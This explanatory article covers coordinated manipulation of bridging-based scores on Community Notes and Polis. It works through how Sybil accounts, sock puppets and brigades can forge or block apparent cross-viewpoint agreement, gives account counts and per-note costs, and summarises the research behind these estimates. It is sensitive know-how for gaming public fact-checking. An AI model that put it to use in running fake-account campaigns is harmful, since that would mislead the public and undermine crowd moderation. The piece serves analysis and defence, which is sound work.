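# Coordinated manipulation of scores that reward agreement across opposing viewpoints

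## What is a bridging-based score, and what counts as faking one?

A bridging-based score is high only when people who usually disagree both approve of an item, such as a comment or a fact-check. In an ordinary vote count, a large enough group can give an item a high score on its own. Several social media companies now use bridging-based scores to decide which user-written fact-checks the public sees. The best-known case is Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. Anyone who wants to get a note shown on a post, or to keep one off it, therefore has a reason to fake agreement between opponents or to disrupt real agreement.

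In an invented example, a post on X claims that a mayor has shut half of the city's fire stations. One volunteer writes an insulting note, which says that the city merged two stations and closed none, and that the mayor's critics cannot count. Another volunteer writes a plain note with the same facts and a link to the council's minutes. Ninety supporters of the mayor and ten critics rate both notes. All the supporters and none of the critics rate the insulting note helpful, giving it 90% approval. The plain note is rated helpful by 72 supporters and 8 critics, or 80% of each group. Ranking by overall approval would put the insulting note first, but a bridging-based score puts the plain note first because the insulting one has no support outside one group.

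### How Community Notes computes the score

Community Notes, which started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, began with a vote count. In an early version, a note needed "helpful" marks on 84% of its ratings. The barbed note would have met that threshold, but the plain note would not. Party loyalty was a problem in the pilot. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that contributors tended to rate notes by their own side as helpful and notes by opponents as unhelpful.

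A team at Twitter developed the replacement, described in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). They adapted matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a table of ratings by estimating a few numbers for each rater and each item. Recommender systems use it to guess what a particular customer will like, but the Twitter team used it to produce one public score per note.

Earlier systems also tried to reward agreement across a divide. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call it "diverse approval" when people who would normally disagree with an item's creator approve of the item. Their earliest example is YourView, an Australian discussion site from the 2013 federal election, which gave participants more credibility when their comments drew support from people on the other side of an issue. Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used, sorts participants into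 two to five groups by their votes and highlights statements with support across the groups. Community Notes places each rater on a continuous line instead of sorting raters into groups.

The model predicts each rating as a sum:

*predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)*

A "not helpful" rating counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. The global mean is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes, and the rater intercept measures how lenient one rater is compared with that average. The rater factor places the rater on the main line of disagreement, and the note factor is the side of that line to which a note appeals. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The bridging-based score is the note intercept, the part of a note's approval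 that neither rater leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains.

To work through the two fire-station notes, we can place the mayor's supporters at −0.5 on the line and the critics at +0.5, and let the global mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.2 for everybody. A note intercept of 0.3 and a note factor of −1 then fit the barbed note's ratings exactly, since the prediction is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for a supporter and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for a critic. The plain note averages 0.8 in both camps, which fits a note intercept of 0.6 and a note factor of 0.

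*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the raters' own numbers stay fixed, this amounts to fitting a line. Each rating is a point, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note factor. The line's height at the midpoint between the camps, after subtracting the raters' general and personal leniency, is the note intercept. In the simple two-camp case, the line must pass through the average of each camp, whether that camp has ninety members or nine thousand, so the size of a camp does not affect the line.

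Real ratings are sparse and noisy, so the fitting procedure also penalizes large estimates. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because the intercept penalty is five times larger, the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible, and a note's intercept reflects only the broad appeal left over. With these penalties applied to every rating, and the two camps held in place, the plain note drops from 0.6 to about 0.44 while the barbed note stays near 0.30. The team chose this caution deliberately because it preferred missing some good notes to publishing bad ones, which it thought would hurt Twitter's reputation.

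X usually publishes a note as "helpful" when the note intercept reaches 0.40. The note's appeal must also not be too lopsided. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic criterion as a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The plain note passes both tests and the barbed note fails both. The 2022 version labelled notes with an intercept of −0.08 or lower "not helpful" and left those between the two cut-offs at "needs more ratings". The platform chose these cut-offs and applies further rules alongside them.

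The algorithm infers each rater factor from that person's past ratings alone. Wojcik and colleagues started with no information about the raters' beliefs and did not program in a left and a right. The forum explainer *Community Notes by X* describes how a single line emerges from the fitting, with negative values corresponding roughly to the American left and positive values to the right. The model has continued to use only this one dimension. In the pilot data, a second dimension reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, and Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might pick up differences in tone or humour instead of outlook. As a result, "people who usually disagree" means people who disagree along this one line. The model treats two raters who are bitterly opposed over a foreign war as being on the same side if their ratings on everything else are alike.

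Twitter's own survey experiments suggest that the score finds better notes than the vote count did, though how much better is less clear. In December 2021, respondents who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than respondents who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old supermajority rule. However, Twitter used that survey to pick the algorithm, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a later wave in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents, the effect was about 26%. The notes chosen by matrix factorisation also appealed more across party lines. In the December comparison, the share of Republicans who found them helpful was about ten percentage points higher than under the baseline methods, and the share of Democrats was about three points higher.

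### The scale of the system and its imitators

X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes. The release of 29 January 2025, which Selvam and colleagues analysed, holds 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Raters chose "helpful" in 59.7% of ratings and "not helpful" in 37.2%, but only 7.9% of notes had "helpful" status, while 4.0% had "not helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. One would expect few notes to be published under a score that discounts one-sided support, even when most ratings are favourable, although many notes also attract few ratings of any kind.

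Meta, TikTok and Google, on YouTube, have all adopted similar systems. Meta planned to start testing its version on 18 March 2025, when around 200,000 people in the United States had signed up, according to its *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). Meta started from X's open-source algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook, Instagram and Threads will start testing Community Notes on March 18*. People who have disagreed in past note ratings must agree before a note appears, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page. TikTok (2025) announced its version, Footnotes, in April 2025 and reported that nearly 80,000 American users had qualified to contribute by the end of July.

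Outsiders can check very little of this. Researchers pointed out in a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, that neither Meta nor TikTok had published its algorithm or given the public access to its notes and ratings. Most of the direct evidence on manipulation comes from X because its system is the only one of these that independent researchers can examine, not necessarily because it is the weakest.

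Ovadya and Thorburn point out that developers can also train AI systems on bridging-based scores by building them into the loss or reward function. A forged agreement would then affect the model's later behaviour as well as the status of a single note.

### Who does the faking

Ovadya and Thorburn list how people might game a bridging signal as an open problem. The problem is hard partly because several quite different kinds of behavior can produce the same row of ratings.

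Sybil accounts are several accounts that one person or group runs and presents as independent people. Selvam and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a number of such accounts, can read all the published notes and ratings, and may rate any note. The deception is about how many people there are. Ten Sybil accounts that all express their owner's real opinions make one rater look like ten, but all ten are still on the same side of the divide between viewpoints.

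A sock puppet is a single account with a false persona, usually that of a member of the opposing side. The disguise has to be in the account's rating history, not in a party slogan on its profile, because the model's only input is ratings. A reader of *Community Notes by X*, surprised that the system used only one dimension, noted that someone who cares about a single foreign-policy cause could vote with the other party on subjects that don't matter to them. Selvam and colleagues study the combination of the two deceptions, in which one operator runs many accounts and makes their viewpoints appear to come from both sides.

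A brigade is a group of real people who agree to rate the same items in the same way, without using false identities. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, whose operator asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note as not helpful. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The timing fits a successful campaign, but it does not show how many subscribers acted on the request, and notes can also lose their status when ordinary ratings come in. *Community Notes by X* relays an anecdote about coordination in the other direction, in which Ukrainian activists organise to get chosen notes rated helpful and accuse Russian opponents of organising to bring notes down.

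Sincere partisans also vote alike, but without coordinating. They dislike a note for political reasons and rate it accordingly. This is not faking by any reasonable definition, and the factor terms exist to absorb it, but it can still keep helpful notes from being published. Truong and colleagues ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. In their full-size simulations, modelled on the sparse pattern of real ratings, it failed to publish more than 40% of the truly helpful notes even when every rater was honest. A good note that never appears is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

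These groups are hard to separate. A brigade and a crowd of like-minded strangers may leave identical ratings, and the evidence of coordination, such as a message in a Telegram channel, is not in the rating data. Truong and colleagues also simulate raters who each act alone in marking down notes they believe to be helpful, which is dishonest but not coordinated. Community Notes gives even honest raters some reason to misreport their views. Contributors gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status, so they may start to predict the outcome instead of judging the note. *Community Notes by X* criticises the design for asking people to do both at once.

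### Forging agreement and blocking it

Synthetic consensus is apparent agreement between opposing sides that coordinated accounts have manufactured. In the model, an attacker raises a note's intercept above 0.40 even though the note lacks the cross-viewpoint support that figure should represent. Suppression means keeping a note that does have such support below the score it needs. Synthetic consensus requires supplying approval that seems to come from both sides, whereas suppression only requires undermining approval that already exists. *Community Notes by X* guesses from the cautious thresholds that a small motivated group would find it much easier to block a note than to manufacture consensus for one.

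Neither definition depends on whether the note is true. Activists with a good cause could get an accurate note published by running accounts on both sides to forge agreement, and a misleading note can pass because both camps sincerely like it. The score estimates how widely people find a note helpful, and faking it means falsifying the evidence for that estimate.

Truong and colleagues use "suppression" more broadly, for an error rate, the share of helpful notes that go unpublished for any reason. Only some of the losses in their figures involve anyone trying to block a note. On the live platform, a forged note that succeeds appears under a post, where other people can see it and rate it down. A suppressed note usually stays at "needs more ratings" with 88% of all other notes, and that label doesn't show whether opponents blocked it or hardly anybody has read it.

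## How can a few accounts create or destroy apparent agreement?

Accounts forge or block agreement by moving the line that Community Notes fits to a note's ratings. Each point's height is the adjusted rating, which is the rating minus both the global mean and the rater's own leniency. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height at zero on the horizontal axis, midway between the camps, is the note intercept.

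Selvam and colleagues set the global mean and the typical rater's leniency at 0.17 each, in line with the averages in X's data. A "helpful" vote therefore has an adjusted rating of 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66, and a "not helpful" vote has an adjusted rating of −0.34. Either camp can have the negative factors, because flipping the sign of every rater factor and every note factor leaves all the predictions unchanged (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*).

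### Forging agreement

The insulting note about the mayor's fire stations is a natural candidate for forged agreement, because only one camp likes it. Suppose that eight supporters of the mayor, all at −0.5, have rated it helpful and eight critics, all at +0.5, have rated it not helpful. If we leave out the penalties on large estimates for now, the best-fitting line runs from 0.66 at the supporters' end to −0.34 at the critics' end. Its slope is −1 and its height at zero is 0.16, far below the 0.40 that X usually requires.

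Recruiting more supporters, the obvious way to cheat, has no effect here. If another hundred people at −0.5 rate the note helpful, the average at that end is still 0.66 and the line does not move. In an ordinary vote count, the same hundred votes would raise the note's approval from 50% to 93%.

Votes from the other end do move the line. If eight accounts at +0.5 rate the note helpful, the critics' end has eight votes of each kind, and its average rises from −0.34 to 0.16. The intercept is then 0.41, which is above the threshold, but the note still fails because its factor, the slope of the line, is exactly −0.5 and must be below 0.5 in size. A ninth account brings the slope to −0.47 and the intercept to 0.42, so the note passes both tests.

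If the supporters are unanimous, the intercept in this example equals 0.16 plus half the share of votes at the critics' end that are helpful. The intercept reaches 0.40 when that share is 48%, and meeting the limit on the note factor requires slightly more than half. The forger therefore needs about as many accounts as there are honest critics who have rated the note, regardless of how many supporters have rated it. If only two honest critics had rated it, two accounts would raise the intercept to 0.41, and a third would also meet the limit on the note factor. Agreement is therefore easiest to forge while few of the note's real opponents have seen it.

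Goyal and colleagues explain that the model also gives every rater equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality, once it has removed the effect of viewpoint. An account created to manipulate scores therefore counts as much as a critic who has rated carefully for years. The correction for leniency can even help the manipulator, because a "helpful" vote from an account with a history of harsh ratings gets a higher adjusted rating, and so has more influence, than one from an average account.

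The penalties pull a new rater's factor towards zero, so the model treats new accounts as neutral until they have rated enough notes to show a leaning. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability, since a neutral rater looks like the kind of person whose approval should count. In the example, fifteen helpful votes from raters at zero would lift the insulting note's intercept to 0.40. The slope would remain at −1, however, and the limit on the note factor would still keep the note from being published. Because of that limit, a forger has to pose as an opponent rather than as a neutral rater.

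### Blocking agreement

If all eight supporters and all eight critics have rated the plain fire-station note helpful, the line is flat at 0.66. Nine "not helpful" votes from accounts at +0.5 pull the critics' end down far enough to bring the intercept just under 0.40. Eight are enough if the limit on the note factor applies, since they tilt the line to exactly −0.5. The limit therefore reduces the number of accounts needed to block a note by one, although it adds one to the number needed to forge agreement.

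| Ratings on the note | Average at −0.5 | Average at +0.5 | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting note: 8 helpful at −0.5, 8 not helpful at +0.5 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.16 | −1.00 |
| The same, plus 100 helpful at −0.5 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.16 | −1.00 |
| The same as the first row, plus 8 helpful at +0.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.41 | −0.50 |
| The same as the first row, plus 9 helpful at +0.5 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.42 | −0.47 |
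| Plain note: 8 helpful at each end | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus 9 not helpful at +0.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.395 | −0.53 |

A note that the public can already see is slightly harder to suppress. According to Selvam and colleagues, X in some cases requires a note that reached 0.40 to fall below 0.39 before it loses its "helpful" status. Based on the intercept alone, nine hostile votes would leave the plain note at 0.395, and a tenth would lower it to 0.38.

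In this simplified version, forging and blocking take almost the same number of votes, but different people can cast them. Forging agreement on the insulting note takes approval from the critics' end, where real people object to it, so the mayor's camp has to create accounts that pass for critics. Blocking the plain note takes disapproval from only one end. Real critics of the mayor who want the false claim to stand uncorrected already hold positions there, earned through sincere ratings. They only have to agree to vote the same way, without false identities, as the Telegram channel described by Columbia Journalism Review asked its subscribers to do. Blockers who could also draw on the other camp, or on neutral newcomers, would need even fewer votes. In the example, six would be enough, either split evenly between the two ends or all cast from the middle.

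Truong and colleagues' simulations show that this kind of blocking can keep one side's notes from being published without visibly disrupting publication for the other side. A group of raters voted down helpful notes that leaned toward one chosen side and rated everything else honestly. Once the group was large enough, none of the targeted side's helpful notes were published, while slightly more of the other side's notes were published than before. The saboteurs were drawn at random from all raters, so the simulations don't directly test a brigade drawn entirely from one end of the viewpoint spectrum.

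The penalties on large estimates make agreement harder to forge and easier to block. When the 0.15 and 0.03 penalties apply to every rating, forging the insulting note past 0.40 takes sixteen accounts at +0.5 instead of eight, and bringing the plain note under 0.40 takes five hostile votes instead of nine. The penalties pull every estimate towards zero, so the insulting note starts further below the threshold and the plain note starts closer to it.

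With the penalties in place, one-sided support does have some effect. Extra supporters at −0.5 can raise the insulting note from 0.14 to about 0.28, but no number of them can raise it to 0.40. The exact figures depend on how the platform scales the penalties. Selvam and colleagues explain that X's production code scales them to the average number of ratings per note in the whole dataset, not to the number on the note being scored. The penalties therefore weigh more on a note with few ratings, and less on a note with many, than they do in the figures above.

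### How an account acquires a position

An account's rater factor comes from its past ratings, so a forger who needs accounts at the critics' end has to build a suitable rating history for them. Selvam and colleagues describe the attack in two phases.

In the first phase, each account rates existing notes as a person with its intended viewpoint would. For example, an account posing as a critic of the mayor rates notes the way critics tend to, so the matrix factorisation places it among them. In the second phase, which takes coordination but no technical skill, all the accounts rate the target note helpful. Because their past ratings usually differ, the algorithm treats their unanimous support as agreement across the divide and raises the note's intercept.

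To check whether the first phase works, Selvam and colleagues added 100 simulated accounts to X's real data and had each rate 100 randomly chosen notes. The accounts aimed for positions spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 but ended up between −0.4 and +0.4. Falling short of the ends makes the attack somewhat harder. In the fire-station example without penalties, eight helpful votes from +0.4 still lift the insulting note's intercept to 0.41, but bringing its slope within the limit takes thirteen. Small errors in placement matter much less. When the researchers moved each account to a random point within 0.15 of its intended position, 99% of the notes they tested needed at most one more rating than before.

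Two features of Community Notes help the attacker. Contributors can choose which notes they rate, so the accounts can all target the same one. X also publishes ratings after only 48 hours, so anyone can run the public code and estimate an account's position. This openness also allowed the researchers to find the problem. They ran their simulation offline on the core matrix factorisation, without touching any live notes, and it left out further checks that the live system has.

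The first phase also makes blocking much more accessible than forging. A brigade of real partisans has already completed it unintentionally by rating notes sincerely. An operator of Sybil accounts has to do the same work artificially, but can then use the accounts on more than one note. Accounts spread along the main line of disagreement can feign agreement on any subject that divides people along that line.

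### Why fake profiles work differently in recommender systems

Shops and streaming services have long had to deal with fake ratings. In a shilling attack, someone adds fake user profiles to a recommender system to promote one product or demote a competitor. These systems often use the same matrix factorisation as Community Notes, but Selvam and colleagues argue that attacks on the two differ in several ways.

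A shilling attacker usually wants to promote or sink a particular item, while an attacker on Community Notes would more naturally build up a stock of accounts that can fake agreement on whichever notes matter later. The Community Notes attacker also has less freedom over the data. Studies of recommender systems often assume that a fake profile can arrive complete, with ratings for any items in the catalogue, but accounts on Community Notes have to add ratings as new notes come in. However, attackers can study Community Notes' public code and data, while the recommenders of Netflix or Amazon are largely closed to outsiders.

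Attackers also need different camouflage on Community Notes than on systems that give more weight to raters with a good reputation. *Robust reputation-based ranking on multipartite rating networks* (2017) examines systems of the second kind. Its "intelligent" attackers earn reputation by rating unrelated items close to each item's existing average, then use that reputation against the target. On Community Notes, agreeing with the average would tend to put an account near the middle of the line, where it cannot reduce a note's slope. An attacker who wants to reduce the slope has to agree with the camp that dislikes the note.

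In 2021, Mujumdar and Kumar studied attacks on an early version of Birdwatch that counted votes. Selvam and colleagues say those findings do not transfer to the bridging algorithm. This is reasonable, because a hundred extra supporters would have decided the outcome under the vote count but make hardly any difference under the bridging algorithm.

### When a "not helpful" vote raises the score

Selvam and colleagues found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes increase its intercept, as a consequence of fitting a line. This can happen when the existing raters are all close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side.

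Suppose only the eight supporters at −0.5 have rated the insulting note, and all found it helpful. Nobody at the critics' end has seen it, so the height of the line at zero is an extrapolation. With the penalties applied to every rating, the intercept is about 0.28 and the slope is −0.69, because the model attributes much of the approval to the raters' shared viewpoint. If a more extreme supporter, at −1, then votes, the intercept rises to 0.33 if the vote is "helpful" and to 0.53 if it is "not helpful".

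The low point at the far left pulls that end of the line down. The eight points at −0.5 hold the line in place there, so the other end tilts up and the height at zero rises. The most extreme supporter's dislike suggests that approval of the note does not grow with support for the mayor. Partisanship therefore no longer explains the eight favourable votes well, and the model attributes them to broad appeal instead. The new slope is only 0.10, so the note would pass both basic tests even though no critics had rated it.

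The algebra shows when to expect this. In the formula that Selvam and colleagues derive for the effect of one additional vote, the value of the rating appears in only one place, multiplied by

*α − β × (new rater's factor)*

Here α is the sum of the existing raters' squared factors plus a small penalty term, and β is the sum of their factors. If the existing raters are balanced between the camps, β is close to zero, the expression is positive, and a higher rating leads to a higher intercept. If they are all on one side, β is large, and the expression can turn negative for a new rater far out on that side. A lower rating then leads to a higher intercept. Because the intercept changes linearly with the new rating, a "somewhat helpful" vote is never a manipulator's best choice.

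Selvam and colleagues restate the condition in terms of how tightly the existing raters cluster:

*variance of existing factors < mean × (new factor − mean) − penalty term*

With a mean of −0.5 and a new rater at −1, the first term on the right is 0.25 and the penalty term is roughly 0.03, so the variance has to be below about 0.22, which does not require a very tight cluster. For a less extreme new rater at −0.7, the limit drops to about 0.07. If the new rater is closer to the centre than the cluster is, the condition cannot hold.

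Selvam and colleagues describe these cases as unusual, and the paradox is probably more a defect in the scoring rule than a practical tool for manipulators. X separately requires approval from both sides, which would stop the note in the example. X's penalty scaling also weakens the effect on notes with very few ratings. Still, an honest rater who dislikes a note may help it, and someone who looks for manipulation only among favourable votes would miss other votes that affect the score.

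### The same weakness in Polis

Coordinated accounts can fake agreement in a similar way on Polis, a consultation tool that sorts participants into opinion groups and measures agreement without matrix factorisation. The stakes can be high, since Taiwan used Polis to deliberate on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*).

Participants in Polis vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short comments by other participants. The software drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven comments. It places the others on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ the most. A clustering method then divides the map into the opinion groups.

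Small and colleagues define what they call group-aware consensus as a product over these groups:

*consensus = product over all groups of (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)*

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree with the comment. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. Because the formula multiplies the fractions, a low value in any one group lowers the score. Small and colleagues present this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

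If 90 of 100 voters in one group and 20 of 100 in the other agree with a comment, its score is 91/102 × 21/102, or 0.18. If forty more people join the first group and agree, the score rises only to 0.19. But if forty sock puppets end up in the second group and agree, 60 of that group's 140 voters now agree, and the score more than doubles to 0.38. A comment would normally need support from about 62% of each group to score that high.

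As with the critics of the fire-station note, the number of sock puppets needed depends on how many real people in the unwilling group vote. If only ten of them had voted and two had agreed, four sock puppets would be enough to raise the score from 0.22 to 0.39. The puppets also have to go through a version of the first phase by voting on at least seven comments in a way that places them in the right group. The example assumes that they do this without changing the groups themselves, but in practice, forty new participants with similar votes might shift the boundaries or form their own cluster.

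Someone trying to block agreement would do best if the software placed the hostile voters in a separate group. A comment that 90 of 100 people support in each of two groups scores 0.80. Adding forty hostile voters to one of those groups reduces the score to 0.57. If the software recognized the forty as a third group, the product would gain another factor of 1/42 and the score would fall to 0.02. Multiplying across groups prevents a real minority from being outvoted, but it also lets a manufactured minority veto a comment.

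Polis makes some things harder for an attacker than Community Notes does. It shows comments one at a time in a partly random order, so the puppets cannot go straight to their target, although they can keep voting until it appears. A forged score also has a less immediate effect. Organisers use the consensus measure to rank comments in a report, so raising a comment's score moves it up the list they read, whereas a note that crosses 0.40 on Community Notes can be shown to the public.

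## How many accounts does it take?

Published estimates range from fewer than ten accounts to a fifth of everyone who rates notes. Selvam and colleagues added ratings to real notes, one note at a time, and found that fewer than ten were often enough to push a note over the threshold. Truong and colleagues simulated a platform and found that nearly all of one side's helpful notes disappeared once between 5% and 20% of raters were dishonest. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that removing at most a hundred real raters from X's data changed the status of thousands of notes.

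These results can all be right because the studies measure different things. Selvam and colleagues count votes on a single note, Truong and colleagues measure the share of dishonest people across a whole platform, and Nudo and colleagues measure how much already depends on the busiest contributors.

### Adding votes to real notes

Selvam and colleagues picked notes less than two weeks old from X's January 2025 data, because X locks a note's status after two weeks. For each note with an intercept below the 0.40 threshold, they estimated how many extra ratings would lift it above the threshold, a number they call the manipulation resistance score. Their program finds the single rating, and the rater's position on the line of disagreement, that would raise the intercept the most. It adds that rating, fits the note's line again and repeats until the note crosses the threshold.

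The researchers ran the calculation with two ranges of positions that the accounts could take. The narrower range, −0.4 to +0.4, was what their 100 simulated accounts had reached. The wider range, −1 to +1, is what real raters occupy.

| Notes with an intercept below | Share that fewer than ten ratings can lift above 0.40, from positions between −0.4 and +0.4 | The same, from positions between −1 and +1 |
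|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the cut-off for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract assumes that the manipulator can place accounts anywhere real raters are. The figure is 7.0% with the positions that the simulated accounts reached. The abstract calls notes with below-median scores "lower quality notes", but the researchers did not fact-check them, and such notes may be accurate or misleading.

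Each row of the table includes the notes in the rows above it, which obscures how much easier notes become to lift as they get closer to the threshold. Fewer than ten ratings can lift about 14% to 20% of the notes between the 25th percentile and the median. If roughly nine in ten notes score below 0.40, which would fit the small share of notes that X publishes, the table implies that fewer than ten ratings can lift somewhat more than half of the notes between 0.24 and 0.40. Notes that already have some support from both camps are therefore much easier to push over the threshold than notes that one camp rejects.

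In the fire-station example, eight supporters of the mayor have rated a note helpful and eight critics have also rated it. With the penalties applied to every rating, the number of accounts a forger needs at the critics' end again depends heavily on how many real critics already like the note.

| Real critics, out of eight, who rate the note helpful | Note intercept before the attack | Accounts needed at +0.5 |
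|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 3 |

If the note had twice as many real ratings in the same proportions, the forger would need about twice as many accounts. X scales the penalties in a way that would lower all three starting scores on such a small note, so the example is a better guide to the pattern than to exact counts.

Ten votes can matter even on a platform with more than a million raters, because many notes receive few ratings. According to Selvam and colleagues, only about half of all notes have 26 or more. Nine extra votes on a note with 26 ratings would make up about a quarter of the new total. They also found that fewer than ten votes could lift some notes with many ratings, mostly those with intercepts between 0.2 and 0.4.

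### Taking a published note down

Selvam and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, looking for the ratings that would most quickly lower the intercepts of notes above 0.40. They report that a handful of hostile votes would bring many of these notes below the threshold. They show this result only as a chart, without percentages to compare with the figures for lifting notes, so it doesn't settle whether lifting or lowering notes is easier on real data.

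A published note sometimes keeps its status until its score falls below 0.39, so the attacker may need an extra vote or two. But raters can tag their votes with reasons, such as missing or unreliable sources, and if a note collects many critical tags, X raises the score it needs from 0.40 to 0.50. The calculation leaves out tags, so it may overstate the number of hostile votes a takedown requires.

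### What the replay leaves out

Selvam and colleagues tested only the core matrix factorisation. The live system has further checks, which look for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes and require favourable votes from raters on both sides. As part of this research, X also added a check that uses solicited ratings. The paper has no table of results with these checks switched on, so outsiders can't tell from it how many of the vulnerable notes would still be vulnerable today. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. They know the system well, and they published an unflattering result about its core. But their employer has an interest in readers believing that the added checks have dealt with the problem, and the paper offers much less evidence for that than for the weakness.

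The replay also includes no votes after the attacker's. But a note that reaches "helpful" status becomes visible to the public and attracts more ratings, including from people who dislike it. In the second row of the fire-station table, nine accounts raise the intercept from 0.25 to just under 0.41. If one more real critic then rates the note not helpful, the intercept drops to 0.389 and the note loses the status. To keep the note up, a manipulator would need spare accounts and would have to keep using them until X locks the status.

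Some of the study's other simplifications may make manipulation look harder than it is. The program adds the best single rating at each step, but choosing the ratings as a set might require fewer of them. It also gives every added account average leniency, even though votes from accounts with a harsher history would count for more. These simplifications probably matter less than the missing checks and the missing response from other raters, although the paper does not compare these effects.

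### The price of one note

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of manipulating a single note at $30.50. Their formula is:

*cost = preparation + (votes × accounts per vote × price of an account) + (votes × price of a vote)*

They treat the preparation, analysing X's public data, as practically free. An account costs $3 a month, because Community Notes requires a verified phone number. A vote costs about $0.05, the price of ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Each account can vote only once on a note, so ten votes require ten accounts, which cost $30 a month, plus $0.50 for the votes.

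The $30.50 figure leaves out most of the work that makes the attack possible. In the paper's simulation, each account rated 100 notes to establish a viewpoint. Ten accounts would have to cast 1,000 ratings, which would add $50 at the paper's price and bring the total to $80.50.

The formula also includes only one month of account costs, although an appendix to the paper mentions that accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same requirement. Paying for the phone numbers for all six months would bring the cost of the ten accounts to $180 and the total to $230.50. The paper doesn't specify whether this would be necessary, so on these assumptions the true figure is somewhere between the original total and $230.50.

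Reusing the accounts lowers the average cost per note, because the accounts and their histories are paid for once and each further note costs only another $0.50 in votes.

| What the estimate covers, for ten accounts | Cost per note |
|---|---|
| One month of account costs and ten votes, as in the paper | $30.50 |
| The same, plus 100 earlier ratings per account | $80.50 |
| The same, with account costs for six months | $230.50 |
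| The last total, spread over 20 notes | $12.00 |

Reuse also makes the accounts easier to catch because, as Selvam and colleagues point out, their shared rating pattern becomes more visible with each target they support. If X removed the accounts after the first note, their full cost would count toward that one note. The formula doesn't include the chance of detection. It also uses the same prices at any scale, although phone numbers might be cheaper in bulk and avoiding detection might become more expensive.

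The researchers designed the formula to compare possible defences, and it does that well enough. In every version above, nearly all the cost comes from acquiring accounts and building their rating histories. A measure that forces a manipulator to have more accounts raises both costs, so it will do more than one that only slows each vote. The $30.50 figure underestimates the real cost of attacking a first note and overestimates the cost of attacking a twentieth. Even $230 would hardly deter an organised campaign. The waiting time may be a bigger obstacle, because someone who wants to influence notes in October would need accounts that existed by April. Real people who have used X for years don't face that delay.

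### Corrupting a share of all raters

Honest and dishonest votes look the same in real data, so Truong and colleagues simulated a platform where they knew each rater's true opinions. It had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed so that a few notes and raters had very many ratings and most had few, as on X. They gave each note a true intercept and factor, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then generated votes from these values with some random noise. They adjusted the model until the mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" votes matched the mix on X, and ran X's open-source algorithm on the simulated ratings.

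In these simulations, a note counts as truly helpful if its true intercept and factor, which the algorithm normally has to estimate, pass X's two basic tests for publication. The study therefore tests whether the algorithm identifies notes with broad approval, not whether those notes are factually correct.

Truong and colleagues report two main error rates. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish. The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful. If 100 notes are truly helpful and the algorithm publishes 60 of them along with 20 that are not, the suppression rate is 40% and the pollution rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Both rates were already between 30% and 40% in the baseline condition, where all raters were honest and neither polarised nor inclined to rate only one side's notes.

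The researchers then made some raters "bad" by swapping their probabilities of voting "helpful" and "not helpful" on helpful notes. In one set of simulations, the swap applied to all helpful notes. Once bad raters made up about 12% of all raters, both error rates approached 100%, meaning the algorithm published almost no helpful notes and most of what it did publish was unhelpful.

When the bad raters coordinated and voted down only one side's helpful notes, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every targeted note. This share is higher than 12%, probably because each coordinated rater misjudges only about half as many notes. But the two sides' suppression rates started to diverge when only about 5% of raters were bad.

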